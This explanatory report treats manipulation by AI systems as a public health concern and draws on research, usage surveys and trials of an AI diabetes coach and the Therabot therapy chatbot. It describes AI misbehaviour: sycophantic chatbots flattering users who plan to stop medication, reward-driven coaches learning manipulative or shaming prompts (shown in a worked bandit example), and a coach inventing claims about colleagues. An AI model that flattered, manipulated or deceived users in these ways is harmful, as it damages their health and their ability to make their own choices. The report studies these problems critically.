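# Manipulation of human behaviour by AI systems as a public health concern

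## What counts as manipulation, and when it becomes a public health matter

AI systems now advise, coach and console very large numbers of people, and can change what those people believe, feel and do about their health. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost anything, including a user's symptoms and marriage. Companion chatbots act as a friend or partner. AI coaches tailor their prompts to a person's data to change habits such as diet or exercise. Much of this influence is welcome, but some of it is manipulation, meaning influence that is hidden or exploits a weakness instead of giving people reasons they could weigh. Treating manipulation as a public health concern means studying it roughly as epidemiologists study tobacco or road injuries, by asking how many people are exposed to it, how it affects them, who fares worst, and what harm could be prevented by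 changes at the source.

Manipulation by AI has only recently been framed as a public health matter. In May 2023 an international group of doctors and public health experts published an analysis in *BMJ Global Health* that named the control and manipulation of people as one of three sets of threats from AI, alongside autonomous weapons and the loss of jobs. BMJ Group's announcement, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, summarises their argument that systems able to analyse huge stores of personal data can also steer behaviour. The experts' examples were elections in Kenya, the United States and France, and they described the harm to health as indirect, through lost trust, social division and conflict. Later writing pays more attention to the individual user. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, lists "sycophantic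 reinforcement" among the potential harms of AI already in use.

### Persuasion and hidden influence

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may correctly explain how exercise benefits the heart and, in the same session, shame the client about their body.

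Philosophers disagree about what exactly is wrong with the shaming. An influential answer comes from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". The influence must be hidden, meaning that the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the choice. Rational persuasion is open, and so is coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one and does so in plain view of the victim. Lying is a kind of manipulation because it plants a false belief, but people can also manipulate without lying. The paper gives a medical example. A psychiatrist who advertises on a health website, where people look for such services, need not be manipulating anyone.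 Under the paper's definition, it would be manipulative to show the advertisement only to people whom a data firm has marked as probably depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst.

On the same account, even well-meant manipulation does harm, which is awkward for health promotion. Someone who secretly steers a friend into eating better and exercising leaves the friend healthier but less able to understand their own choices. Susser and colleagues accept that the benefit can outweigh the harm, for instance when a life is in immediate danger, though they expect such cases to be rare. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who thinks a technology erodes autonomy has to test the claim. This should suit public health researchers, since it turns a philosophical assumption into something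 they can measure.

Guilt trips are a harder case for the hidden-influence view. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses them to argue that covertness is a poor test of manipulation, since the target often knows perfectly well what is going on. Susser and colleagues argue that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a covert one, and that people who notice a pressure can allow for it as they do for any other. The dispute therefore depends on whether noticing a pressure disarms it. It may do so for a rested adult deciding about a magazine subscription, but this is much less clear for a lonely person whose companion app has just sent a message about missing them. El-Sayed and colleagues include such cases by using the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between manipulation that bypasses reason and manipulation that overpowers it by stirring emotions the person is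 fully aware of. For health purposes, the wider definition, which covers both hidden influence and the exploitation of weaknesses, seems more useful, although it leaves the boundary with ordinary emotional appeal blurred.

### Vulnerability, dark patterns and sycophancy

People are vulnerable when influence is more likely to harm them. Vulnerability may last, as with old age or chronic illness, or pass within hours. In *Algorithmic seduction*, an opinion article, James, Karthik and colleagues (2026) name fatigue, stress and loneliness, and imagine a person who cannot sleep and begins to see advertisements for expensive health products just then. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, who concluded that vulnerability depends on more than membership of a marginalised group. Using an AI agent, a system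 that acts on a person's behalf, can itself make people vulnerable, because those who trust the agent tell it more and rely on it more. The experts also thought, though they had not measured it, that slight, persistent influence might be more dangerous than an overt attack because it accumulates without people noticing.

Companies can design products to exploit users' weaknesses. A dark pattern is a design feature that steers users towards choices that serve the product at their own expense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions the "roach motel" subscription, which is very easy to start and much harder to cancel. Designers generally craft such features by hand, so an investigator can in principle find out who chose them.

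Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong or at risk. Often nobody asked for it, since it can emerge from training. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and pleasing answers tend to earn better ratings. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained this way probably has an incentive to win the rater's approval by any means it can find, including manipulation. As a result, a chatbot may congratulate a user who announces a plan to stop taking a medicine.

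### Four features and one reminder

Definitions of manipulation that assume a human manipulator work poorly when nobody intended to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider incentives, intent, covertness and harm separately when they examine manipulation.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram of how the system's actions affect its reward. The incentive exists if any path from actions to reward passes through the user's mood, beliefs or habits. A video recommender rewarded for total viewing time has such a path, because a user with a stronger viewing habit watches more next month. A system with this incentive may still not influence users if it has had too little data or training to learn how.

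Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if an observer can understand it as planning how the effect will serve its objective, a definition that makes no claim about consciousness. Under one test they discuss, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is the hardest condition to check because it depends on a model's internal workings, which are hard to read. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests a legal approach, in which a court or regulator imputes intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, or effects that someone should have foreseen, as in negligence.

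Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not accept it. They leave open whether the person only has to realise that software is at work or must also understand what its makers trained it to achieve. The natural test for harm is whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. This requires a baseline that accounts for how people change anyway, often for the better, and choosing one is partly a value judgement.

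Jenkins and colleagues provide a good test case, in which an AI agent prompts its user to stand up. The agent may do so because the user's vital signs suggest a health risk, or mainly because an insurer has set targets for its customers' behaviour. The user could see the same message in either case.

The two reminders are easy to tell apart by their incentives, provided someone can inspect them, because one agent's success depends on the user's health and the other's on a compliance figure. Their intent also differs, though the contract between the insurer and the app's maker would probably be better evidence of this than the software. Covertness depends on what the user knows. A customer who signed up for a discount and sees that the insurer is tracking compliance is being persuaded in a fairly ordinary way, but one who thinks the reminder is about their heart does not know its purpose,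 which is what matters. Even the agent that serves the user's health would, on Susser and colleagues' view, wrong the user if it waited for the moment when they were most suggestible and concealed this.

Whether an influence is manipulative and whether it damages health are separate questions that need separate evidence. The two reminders don't differ in harm, at least at first, because standing up does much the same for the body whoever wanted it. An investigator who measured only blood pressure might rate them equally good and miss the manipulation, while one who looked only for hidden motives might condemn an app that was making people healthier. A difference in harm would show on a day when the user had a fever and ought to rest, because the insurer's target would still apply.

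### When a harm belongs to public health

When an AI system deceives one user, that is a matter for a doctor or a court. A harm becomes a public health matter when many people are exposed to its cause, researchers can measure the harm, some people are at greater risk than others, and individuals cannot prevent it just by being careful.

Exposure is the easiest of these to establish. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. Work and searching for information were the most common uses. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 20% of US adults used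 chatbots for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The US has more than 260 million adults, so 4% is over 10 million people. In a UK survey that formed part of a month-long trial of AI companionship, 33% had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. The yearly figure combines two purposes, so it is not directly comparable with the American ones.

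Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do. In a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily, according to Courthouse News. Pew Research Center found in the same survey that 12% had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. The JED Foundation, a mental health advocacy group, found a far higher figure in its survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Much of the gap between 12% and two-thirds is probably due to differences in what the surveys counted. One 17-year-old told NPR that when she has too many tasks, she gets a chatbot to help put them in order. She would fit JED's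 description but might well have answered no to Pew's question about emotional support. Anyone who estimates harm by multiplying a rate by the number of "emotional" users needs to specify which figure they are using.

Use also varies sharply with age among adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives 20% for those under 30 and 2% for those aged 65 and over. This difference in exposure is not the same as a difference in risk, because a group that rarely uses chatbots may still include the people whom a single bad encounter would hurt most.

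Individual caution can prevent only some of the harm. NPR reports that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Common Sense Media (2026), an online safety group, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, and more than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. Such conversations may also have limited effect. Susser and colleagues argue that a warning does not neutralise manipulation unless people also know who is manipulating them, how and why. These limits shift attention to how companies train, design and sell these products, and to the law, where legislators have written their own definitions.

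### What a small average shift does

An effect too small for any one user to notice can matter a great deal across millions of users. Suppose that scores on a depression questionnaire follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that 5% of a chatbot's users score above the threshold for illness. The threshold is then 1.645 standard deviations above the average, where the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. If the chatbot raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, that is about enough to move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people to the 54th place. But the threshold is now only 1.545 standard deviations above the new average, and about 6.1% of users score above it. Among 10 million users, that means about 112,000 more people in the illness range. A doctor with 100 of these users as patients would see roughly one extra case and have no reason to suspect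 a common cause.

In symbols, the share above the threshold is 1 − Φ(1.645 − d), where d is the shift in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Other shifts give other totals:

| Change in users' scores | Share above the threshold | Difference per 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone improves by 0.1 | 4.1% | about 95,000 fewer |
| No change | 5.0% | none |
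| Everyone worsens by 0.1 | 6.1% | about 112,000 more |
| Everyone worsens by 0.2 | 7.4% | about 242,000 more |
| One user in ten, picked at random, worsens by 1.0 | 7.1% | about 210,000 more |

These numbers are illustrative and describe no actual product. Real scores rarely follow a perfect bell curve, a high score on a questionnaire is not a diagnosis, and a shift that fades in a week matters less than one that lasts. Still, the table suggests that an app that helps people a little, on average, could prevent almost as many cases as a slightly harmful one creates. It also shows that harm concentrated in a tenth of users produces nearly twice as many extra cases as a shift of 0.1 in every user, even though the average shift is the same. Health planners therefore need to know how the effect varies between users as well as its average.

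### How researchers separate cause from coincidence

The arithmetic is useful only if the chatbot caused the shift. In the JED survey, students who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or students already in distress are more likely to turn to AI. If the second explanation is right, the association is a selection effect, produced by who uses the product. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist who was not involved in the survey, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest both explanations may be true.

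A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out much alike, even in respects that nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute later differences in outcomes to the condition. A simple two-group trial needs about 1,570 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with 200 people in total that finds no significant effect could easily have missed any of the harmful shifts in the table. Trials are also poorly suited to studying the worst outcomes. No ethics committee would let researchers assign a suicidal person to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, and a harm that affects one user in 100,000 will hardly ever appear among a few thousand volunteers. Evidence on those outcomes has to come from case reports,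 court files and companies' own data.

Researchers also look for a dose-response relationship, which is how an effect changes as the amount or strength of exposure rises. If people who use a chatbot more fare steadily worse, a causal explanation becomes somewhat more believable, but heavy users choose how much they use it and may do so because they are already distressed. Randomising the dose is better. Researchers can assign people to different amounts of use, or to versions of a chatbot designed to build a stronger or weaker bond with the user. The relationship may not be a straight line. If a little use helps and a lot hurts, a study that only compares users with non-users could average the two effects and find nothing.

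## An AI coach for people at risk of diabetes

People with prediabetes have blood sugar above the normal range but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes. About 97.6 million American adults have the condition, according to *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2025). The standard remedy is the Diabetes Prevention Program, a year of coaching on diet, exercise and weight. *The Outsized Significance of A New Study of AI in Diabetes Prevention* (Shaywitz, 2025) reports that the original version cut new cases of diabetes by 58% over three years compared with a placebo, and that later versions have usually achieved about half that reduction. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that only 2.4% of eligible adults take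 part. An AI coach that worked as well as a human one could reach many more. It is also a favourable case of AI influence, because its users have asked for help to change.

### The trial

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), published in the medical journal JAMA, reports a randomised trial of an AI coach in 368 adults with prediabetes who were overweight or obese. The participants lived around Baltimore, Maryland, and Reading, Pennsylvania. Their median age was 58, and 71% were women, 61% white, 27% Black and 6% Hispanic.

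The researchers randomly assigned 183 participants to an app called Sweetch, which came with a wireless scale. The app sent personalised notifications about activity, diet and weight, and offered lessons, tracking charts and a leaderboard, without a human coach. The researchers referred the other 185 to human-led programmes with at least 22 sessions over the year. Most of these programmes met by video call because of the pandemic. After the referral, the researchers did nothing to encourage either group to take part.

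Participants succeeded if they met a composite outcome, which combined several measures. They had to keep their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over the past few months, below 6.5% throughout. By 12 months they also had to have lost 5% of their body weight, lost 4% while averaging 150 minutes of exercise a week, or lowered their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. The systematic review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for each part and for completion.

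| Result | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Met the composite outcome | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of body weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points (those who began in the prediabetes range) | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |

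The researchers designed the trial to show that the app was no more than 15 percentage points worse than human coaching, not that it was better. The observed difference was −0.2 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 4.9 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a plausible worst case of −8.2 points, which is within the 15-point margin. But that margin was generous, since human coaches succeeded 32% of the time and an app with a true success rate of 17% would be exactly at the limit. Even a difference of −8.2 points would mean about 80 fewer successes per 1,000 people referred.

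More people started with the app, so, as Shaywitz points out, human coaches did slightly better with the people they reached. Assuming everyone who succeeded had started, the success rates among starters were 34% for the app and 39% for the coaches. This comparison is no longer randomised, and people who turned up for scheduled video sessions may have been keener than people who only had to install an app. The completion rates are not quite comparable either. In Abusamaan and colleagues' protocol, completing the human programme meant attending at least eight sessions in the first six months and staying for nine months, while completing the app programme meant using the app in at least eight separate weeks over the same periods.

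EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* describes a follow-up in which participants rated human coaching higher than the app in every domain. In the app group, 46.5% would have preferred a human coach, compared with only 31.5% of the human-coached group who would have preferred the app.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show how many people would have succeeded without any programme. An older trial suggests that the number might be substantial. It compared *Alive-PD*, an automated programme of tailored emails and weekly goals, with usual care. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* reports that average HbA1c fell by 0.26 percentage points over six months with the programme and by 0.18 points with usual care. The average fall in the usual-care group was close to the 0.2 points that counted as success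 in the JAMA trial. *Alive-PD* still lowered HbA1c by 0.08 points more than usual care, but this is much less than the 0.26 points that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

The participants were also a select group. They had to read English and own a smartphone, and ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025) cites an editorial's caution that they were relatively motivated and comfortable with technology. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) analysed 151 people from the app group. Nearly two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, and their median moderate or vigorous activity was already 250 minutes a week at the outset. The researchers excluded anyone with an eating disorder, a major psychiatric disorder, dementia or a substance problem. This was sensible for safety,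 but some of those people are probably the most likely to be hurt by daily messages about weight.

It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* notes that the trial compared two complete programmes and did not isolate the AI component. Lalani and colleagues examined which features participants thought had helped them. Half chose the digital scale, and only 29% chose the notifications, which contain most of the personalisation. The scale, which sends its readings to a chart, may account for much of the programme's effect.

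### How an adaptive coach chooses its prompts

An adaptive coach works in a repeating cycle that starts with collecting data on what the person is doing. Sweetch automatically collects steps, sleep, location and calendar entries, and users add meals and weight. The software uses these data to estimate what stands in the person's way and when they might welcome a message. If the calendar is full, for example, the obstacle may be lack of time, so the software might wait for a gap between meetings and then suggest something short.

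After choosing a message, the coach observes the response, updates its estimate of how well that message works in that situation, and repeats the process. Engineers call this general method "reinforcement learning" and the number the software tries to increase the "reward". *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), an early activity coach, counted the steps a person took in the 30 minutes after each moment when the app could send a suggestion. Seven of its first eight users walked more in those half-hours than they had in a week without suggestions, though there was no comparison group.

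The simplest version is a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to spend money on all of them to find out which pays best. A coach choosing among several prompts has a similar problem, since each poor prompt it tries uses up a chance to send a good one.

Suppose an AI coach has two prompts. The "walk" prompt says it is dry outside and suggests ten minutes on foot. The "ranking" prompt says someone has overtaken the user on the leaderboard and invites them to look. The coach tries each prompt twice and records two results.

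| Day | Prompt | Steps in the next half-hour | Minutes in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk | 600 | 1 |
| 2 | Ranking | 300 | 5 |
| 3 | Walk | 800 | 1 |
| 4 | Ranking | 100 | 7 |

If the reward is steps, the walk prompt averages 700 and the ranking prompt 200, so on day 5 the coach sends the walk prompt. It rains, and the user takes only 400 steps. The coach updates its average with a simple rule:

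new average = old average + (latest result − old average) ÷ number of times sent

This gives 700 + (400 − 700) ÷ 3 = 600, so the walk prompt stays well ahead. If the coach always sent the leading prompt, a good prompt that happened to fail the first two times might never be sent again. The coach therefore picks a prompt at random one time in ten and sends the current leader the other nine times. With two prompts, it sends the leader about 95% of the time. A more elaborate coach would keep separate averages for wet and dry days, or for mornings and evenings.

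Now change the reward to minutes in the app and leave everything else alone. The walk prompt averages 1 minute and the ranking prompt 6, so on day 5 the coach sends the ranking prompt, and it goes on doing so. If the averages from the first four days hold up over the next 100 notifications, the two coaches produce these totals:

| Reward | Walk prompts sent | Ranking prompts sent | Total steps | Total minutes in the app |
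|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 95 | 5 | 67,500 | 125 |
| Minutes in the app | 5 | 95 | 22,500 | 575 |

The second coach's user walks a third as much after its prompts as the first coach's user does, and spends more than four times as long looking at a screen. Both coaches run the same code on the same phone with the same stock of messages. Nobody had to write a manipulative prompt and, as with the insurer's reminder to stand up, no single notification would reveal the difference.

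Published accounts of Sweetch describe its reward differently. Abusamaan and colleagues write that the software checks whether a message "leads to action". *AI for Diabetes Prevention*, a lecture by the trial's lead investigator (Mathioudakis, 2026), describes the software as learning which prompts, content and timing "elicited engagement". These may amount to the same thing if going for a walk counts as engagement, but if engagement means opening the app, the coach was partly optimising something other than health. A basic question for a health regulator to ask about any such product would be what its software is rewarded for, and the maker could easily answer it.

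### How well AI coaching works elsewhere

Studies that isolate the effect of the learning algorithm have had mixed results. In a 24-week randomised trial in San Francisco, 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression received messages chosen by a learning algorithm, messages chosen at random, or only a weekly question about mood. Daily steps rose by 19% with the algorithm, 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% with the mood question. Ekwunife and colleagues describe a six-month study of 1,048 adults in rural India that found no difference between AI-personalised and fixed WhatsApp messages in body mass index or in the odds of exercising for half an hour a day. The Indian study was much larger but not randomised, and its two messages a week may have been too few for personalisation to matter.

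Effects across large populations tend to be modest. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports on a health app that sent personalised prompts to 84,764 randomly selected users for 12 weeks. They walked 6.17% more than users who got none. For someone who walks 3,000 steps a day, this is about 185 extra steps, or two minutes of walking. Notifications cost little to send, so even this increase could be worthwhile if it lasts. Users who opened three or more prompts walked 78% more than users who opened none, but most of that gap is probably a selection effect.

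*Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier trials) of chatbots for activity, diet and sleep, which found small to moderate benefits that varied widely and did not last well. In the JAMA trial, Lalani and colleagues found that the median participant opened the app on 98 of about 330 days, and less often as the year went on. People who used it most had 2.6 times the odds of success of those who used it least. The researchers do not treat this link as causal, and early success may have kept people using the app. Younger and heavier participants used it least. If the people at greatest metabolic risk stop using a coach, it could widen the health gap it was meant to close.

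Drop-out can also make a product look more effective than it is. Ekwunife and colleagues found only one randomised trial, the one in JAMA, among 11 studies of AI coaching and related tools for diabetes risk, and 10 of the 11 tested commercial products. One company's study reported an average weight loss of 4.1% after a year, but only 414 of its 3,933 members had supplied a weight at that point. People who have regained weight are presumably less likely to weigh themselves and report the result.

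In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 54 people to use an activity app with or without a coach built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Over four weeks, people with the AI coach spent more than five times as long in the app. Activity rose in both groups, with no visible advantage for those who had the coach, though the study was too small and short to rule out a modest one. People with the coach also reported enjoying exercise more and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal, which might lead to more exercise later. But a company that judged the coach by minutes of use would have considered it a large success, even though it had added no measurable exercise.

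### Pressure towards a goal the user chose

A coach rewarded for steps can still harm its users. Suppose the invented coach has a third prompt: "You have missed your goal three days running. Have you given up?" If users average 760 steps in the half hour after this prompt, compared with 700 after the walk prompt, the coach will switch to it. The reward does not include how users feel, and because it covers only half an hour, it does not account for any who delete the app two months later because they dread its messages. The coach would have learned by trial and error to shame people in pursuit of a goal they chose themselves.

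Defenders of persuasive health technology reply that it isn't manipulative when users consent to it and choose the goal. These users know that the app is meant to change their behaviour, want the change and can uninstall the app. *Behavior change beyond intervention* (Kaptelinin, Kilic and Lindgren, 2026) distinguishes change driven by outsiders, such as clinicians, from change driven by the person, and argues that technology should support the person's own efforts. It also cites a definition of persuasive systems that excludes coercion and deception, but notes that other researchers have challenged this definition. *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare* (Maalouly, Rossi and Rossi, 2026) makes a similar distinction and asks designers to disclose that the coach is an AI, state its persuasive goals and let users opt out.

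Consent settles whose goal the coach serves and removes much of the secrecy that makes influence manipulative, but it covers only what the user knows about. Someone who signs up for help with walking has not agreed to a coach that maximises screen time, and agreeing to reminders in January is not obviously agreeing to whatever the algorithm has learned by June. Sweetch users could turn notifications off but could not change their timing or frequency. Good intentions do not guarantee honest messages either. In one of Maalouly and colleagues' own examples, an AI coach tells a teacher who is trying to quit smoking that a breathing exercise "worked for colleagues". Unless the system has evidence about those colleagues, that claim is made up.

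A coach could ask for more specific consent by showing users what it is rewarded for and letting them rule out certain tactics. Some people want a coach who is hard on them, and they might keep the third prompt. Step counts alone cannot distinguish these users from people who walk because they feel ashamed.

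## A therapy chatbot tested in a clinical trial

Therabot is a chatbot that conducts psychotherapy by text message. A team at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire built it with generative AI, which writes each reply instead of choosing from prewritten ones. The team's trial of Therabot, published in the medical journal NEJM AI in March 2025, was the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. Therabot is designed to change how people think about themselves, whereas the AI coach for prediabetes mostly encouraged people to eat better and move more. Therabot's users are also depressed, anxious or at risk of an eating disorder, so they are probably more vulnerable if its influence is harmful.

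### How the researchers built and supervised it

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, began work on the chatbot in 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that Jacobson told the agency's advisers that early models, trained on peer-support forums and on transcripts of real psychotherapy, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write training conversations by hand, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test the thoughts and habits that keep them unwell. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that more than 90% of replies from earlier versions were consistent with good therapeutic practice, which gave the team the confidence to start a trial.

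Up to one reply in ten might still fall short, so the team added human supervision. A classifier, a separate program that sorts messages by risk, looked for signs of a crisis. When it found them, the chatbot kept talking to the user and a flashing button offered a direct line to emergency services, according to Crisis Now. A member of the care team would also phone or text the user to assess the danger. Staff read every message in near real time, so the trial tested the chatbot together with its human supervisors.

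### The trial

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of Therabot with 210 adults, recruited across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks. They could keep using it for another four weeks, but the prompts stopped.

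Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the results that most news reports repeated. Among Therabot users, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, symptoms of anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. These percentages compare users with themselves at the start of the trial. The NEJM AI paper also reports results for the waiting-list group, and the table shows the average change in questionnaire scores after eight weeks. The effect size is the researchers' estimate of the difference between the groups, in standard deviations, at four and eight weeks.

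| Condition | Therabot | Waiting list | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −7.9 points | −4.2 points | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Anxiety | −3.2 points | −1.1 points | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Risk of an eating disorder | −10.2 points | −3.7 points | 0.63 to 0.82 |

Researchers conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large. But people with depression who got no chatbot still improved by more than half as much as those who did, so Therabot can't account for the whole 51% improvement. The eating disorder result is more relevant to prevention than to treatment because, as *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out, these participants were at high risk but did not have an established disorder.

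Staff had to step in 28 times, 15 times after a safety concern, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from the chatbot, such as medical advice. Interventions were rare relative to the 26,000 or so messages users sent, but not relative to the number of users. At the same rate per user, a million similar patients would need about 140,000 safety interventions.

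### Why a waiting list can flatter a treatment

Many people seek help when they feel worst and would have felt somewhat better a month later anyway. A waiting list measures that recovery, but it does not account for the effects of receiving an intervention of any kind. Therabot users had an appealing new app, daily reminders to reflect on their mood and a reason to expect improvement. People on the waiting list knew they had none of this. Some may have been disappointed, and some may have put off looking for other help because the app was coming. Both groups rated their own symptoms, knowing which group they were in.

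If scores fell by 8 points with a chatbot, by 4 on a waiting list and by 6 with a pleasant app that contains no therapy, the chatbot would appear to lower scores by 4 points compared with the waiting list, but its therapeutic content would account for only 2 of those points. The FDA's advisers concluded that waiting lists "may not be ideal controls" for such studies, according to the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), and Heinz and colleagues themselves call for an active comparison.

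Many patients would get no treatment without the chatbot, so a waiting list may resemble their actual alternative. This argument has been weaker since ChatGPT was released, because someone who cannot get a therapist can now describe their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot in a few seconds. A specialised product ought to improve on that.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. On a standard depression questionnaire, ChatMind outperformed no chatbot by 0.47 standard deviations, and ChatGPT did so by 0.44. On a second depression scale, on anxiety and on wellbeing, neither chatbot was significantly better than no chatbot. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. Only 39% of ChatMind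 users completed all their sessions, compared with a self-reported 62% of the ChatGPT group. The study was a small pilot designed to detect only a very large effect, and its participants were not patients. It gives no evidence that a specialised chatbot works better than a general one, but it cannot rule out a useful advantage.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) describes a study of distressed university students in which those using an AI platform had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy. This is the most favourable result of this kind, and face-to-face therapy is a demanding comparison. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports a null result among women around the time of birth. A trial of 540 people compared a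 chatbot from the British company Limbic with a digital workbook. According to *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a vendor's blog post, the clearest gain was in use, with people spending 3.8 times as long on the chatbot as on the workbook. Anxiety fell further among people who chose to use the chatbot's personalisation features, but this may be a selection effect.

A second Limbic trial measured skill at delivering therapy rather than patients' recovery. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text session, and that Limbic's system delivered cognitive behavioural therapy better than licensed therapists or an unmodified language model. The result is encouraging, but depression usually takes more than one session to improve.

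Pooled results are more modest than Therabot's. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of depression and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.62. Across eight studies of anxiety, the effect was 0.03, which is close to zero. Therabot may be better than the chatbots in those studies, or its comparison may have been easier to beat. It is hard to say how much each explains the difference without a trial of Therabot against an active alternative.

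### The bond and what it is for

The "therapeutic alliance" is the trust and collaboration between a patient and their therapist. Therabot's users rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as patients in outpatient therapy rate theirs, although the trial did not include human therapists for comparison. Users often started conversations themselves, including in the middle of the night. Jacobson told Dartmouth that the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend", and suspected that they found it easier to talk to a listener that could not judge them.

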